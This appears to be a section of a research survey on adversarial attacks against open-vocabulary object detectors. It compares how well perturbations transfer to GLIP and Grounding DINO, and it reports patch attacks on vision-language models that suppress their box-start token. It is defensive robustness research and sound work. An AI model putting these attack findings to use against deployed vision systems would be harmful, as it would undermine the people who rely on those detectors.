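### Detectors that learn from images and text

Three of the detectors in the table above are open-vocabulary, meaning they look for whatever the user names in text. Grounding DINO does this by comparing image regions with the text, and GLIP works similarly. Both learn from several detection datasets and from pictures paired with phrases or captions.

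Nguyen and colleagues tested whether EBAD perturbations transfer to such detectors. They computed the perturbations with four older surrogates (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, FCOS and SSD) and a budget of 10, then compared them with random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives relative drops in mAP (%) on 5,000 COCO images for some of the victims.

| Victim | Backbone | Random noise | EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
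| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 23.3 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 25.5 |
| RTMDet-L | convolutional | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| GLIP | Swin-T | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| GLIP | Swin-L | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Grounding DINO | Swin-T | 2.9 | 9.1 |
| Grounding DINO | Swin-B | 2.5 | 6.1 |

The attack did much less damage to GLIP and Grounding DINO than to the older detectors, and noise explains around a third of the damage to those two. Image–text pretraining may not be the reason, because RTMDet, a recent one-stage detector without it, held up about as well as the small versions of GLIP and Grounding DINO. Detectors with larger backbones also held up better than those with smaller ones. Even with GLIP as one of the two surrogates, Grounding DINO lost only 5% to 8%.

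An attacker with the weights of an open-vocabulary detector can fool it. The patches by Liang and colleagues fooled the two versions of Grounding DINO 55% and 64% of the time across all three datasets, close to the 62% for RT-DETRv2. They fooled YOLO-World, which is also open-vocabulary, only 18% of the time, so pretraining on text doesn't give consistent protection.

The form of a model's output can be an architectural obstacle too, independent of the backbone. Liang and colleagues also attacked five vision-language models, which generate a box as a sequence of tokens. Two of them start each box with a special marker, and patches that made this marker less likely succeeded 55% and 58% of the time. The other three write coordinates as ordinary text, so there is no single marker to suppress, and the patches succeeded only 9% to 20% of the time.

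Nguyen and colleagues describe all their detectors as pretrained on COCO, but for GLIP and Grounding DINO, COCO is only one of several sources of training data. Perturbations from COCO surrogates transfer poorly to these victims, even though the victims have learned from the same photographs. This suggests that shared data does little to help transfer when the backbone and the rest of the training are different.

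The dataset label is also less useful for predicting which mistakes are possible. A VOC detector can't report a refrigerator, but Grounding DINO can if the user's prompt includes the word. To make an open-vocabulary detector output a particular false label, an attacker needs to know the prompt more than the categories in any training set.

A clearer test would be to train two copies of the same open-vocabulary detector, one with COCO in its training data and one without, and attack both with the same perturbations from a surrogate trained on COCO. If both lost about the same amount of accuracy, knowing that a victim was trained on COCO would give the attacker little information.
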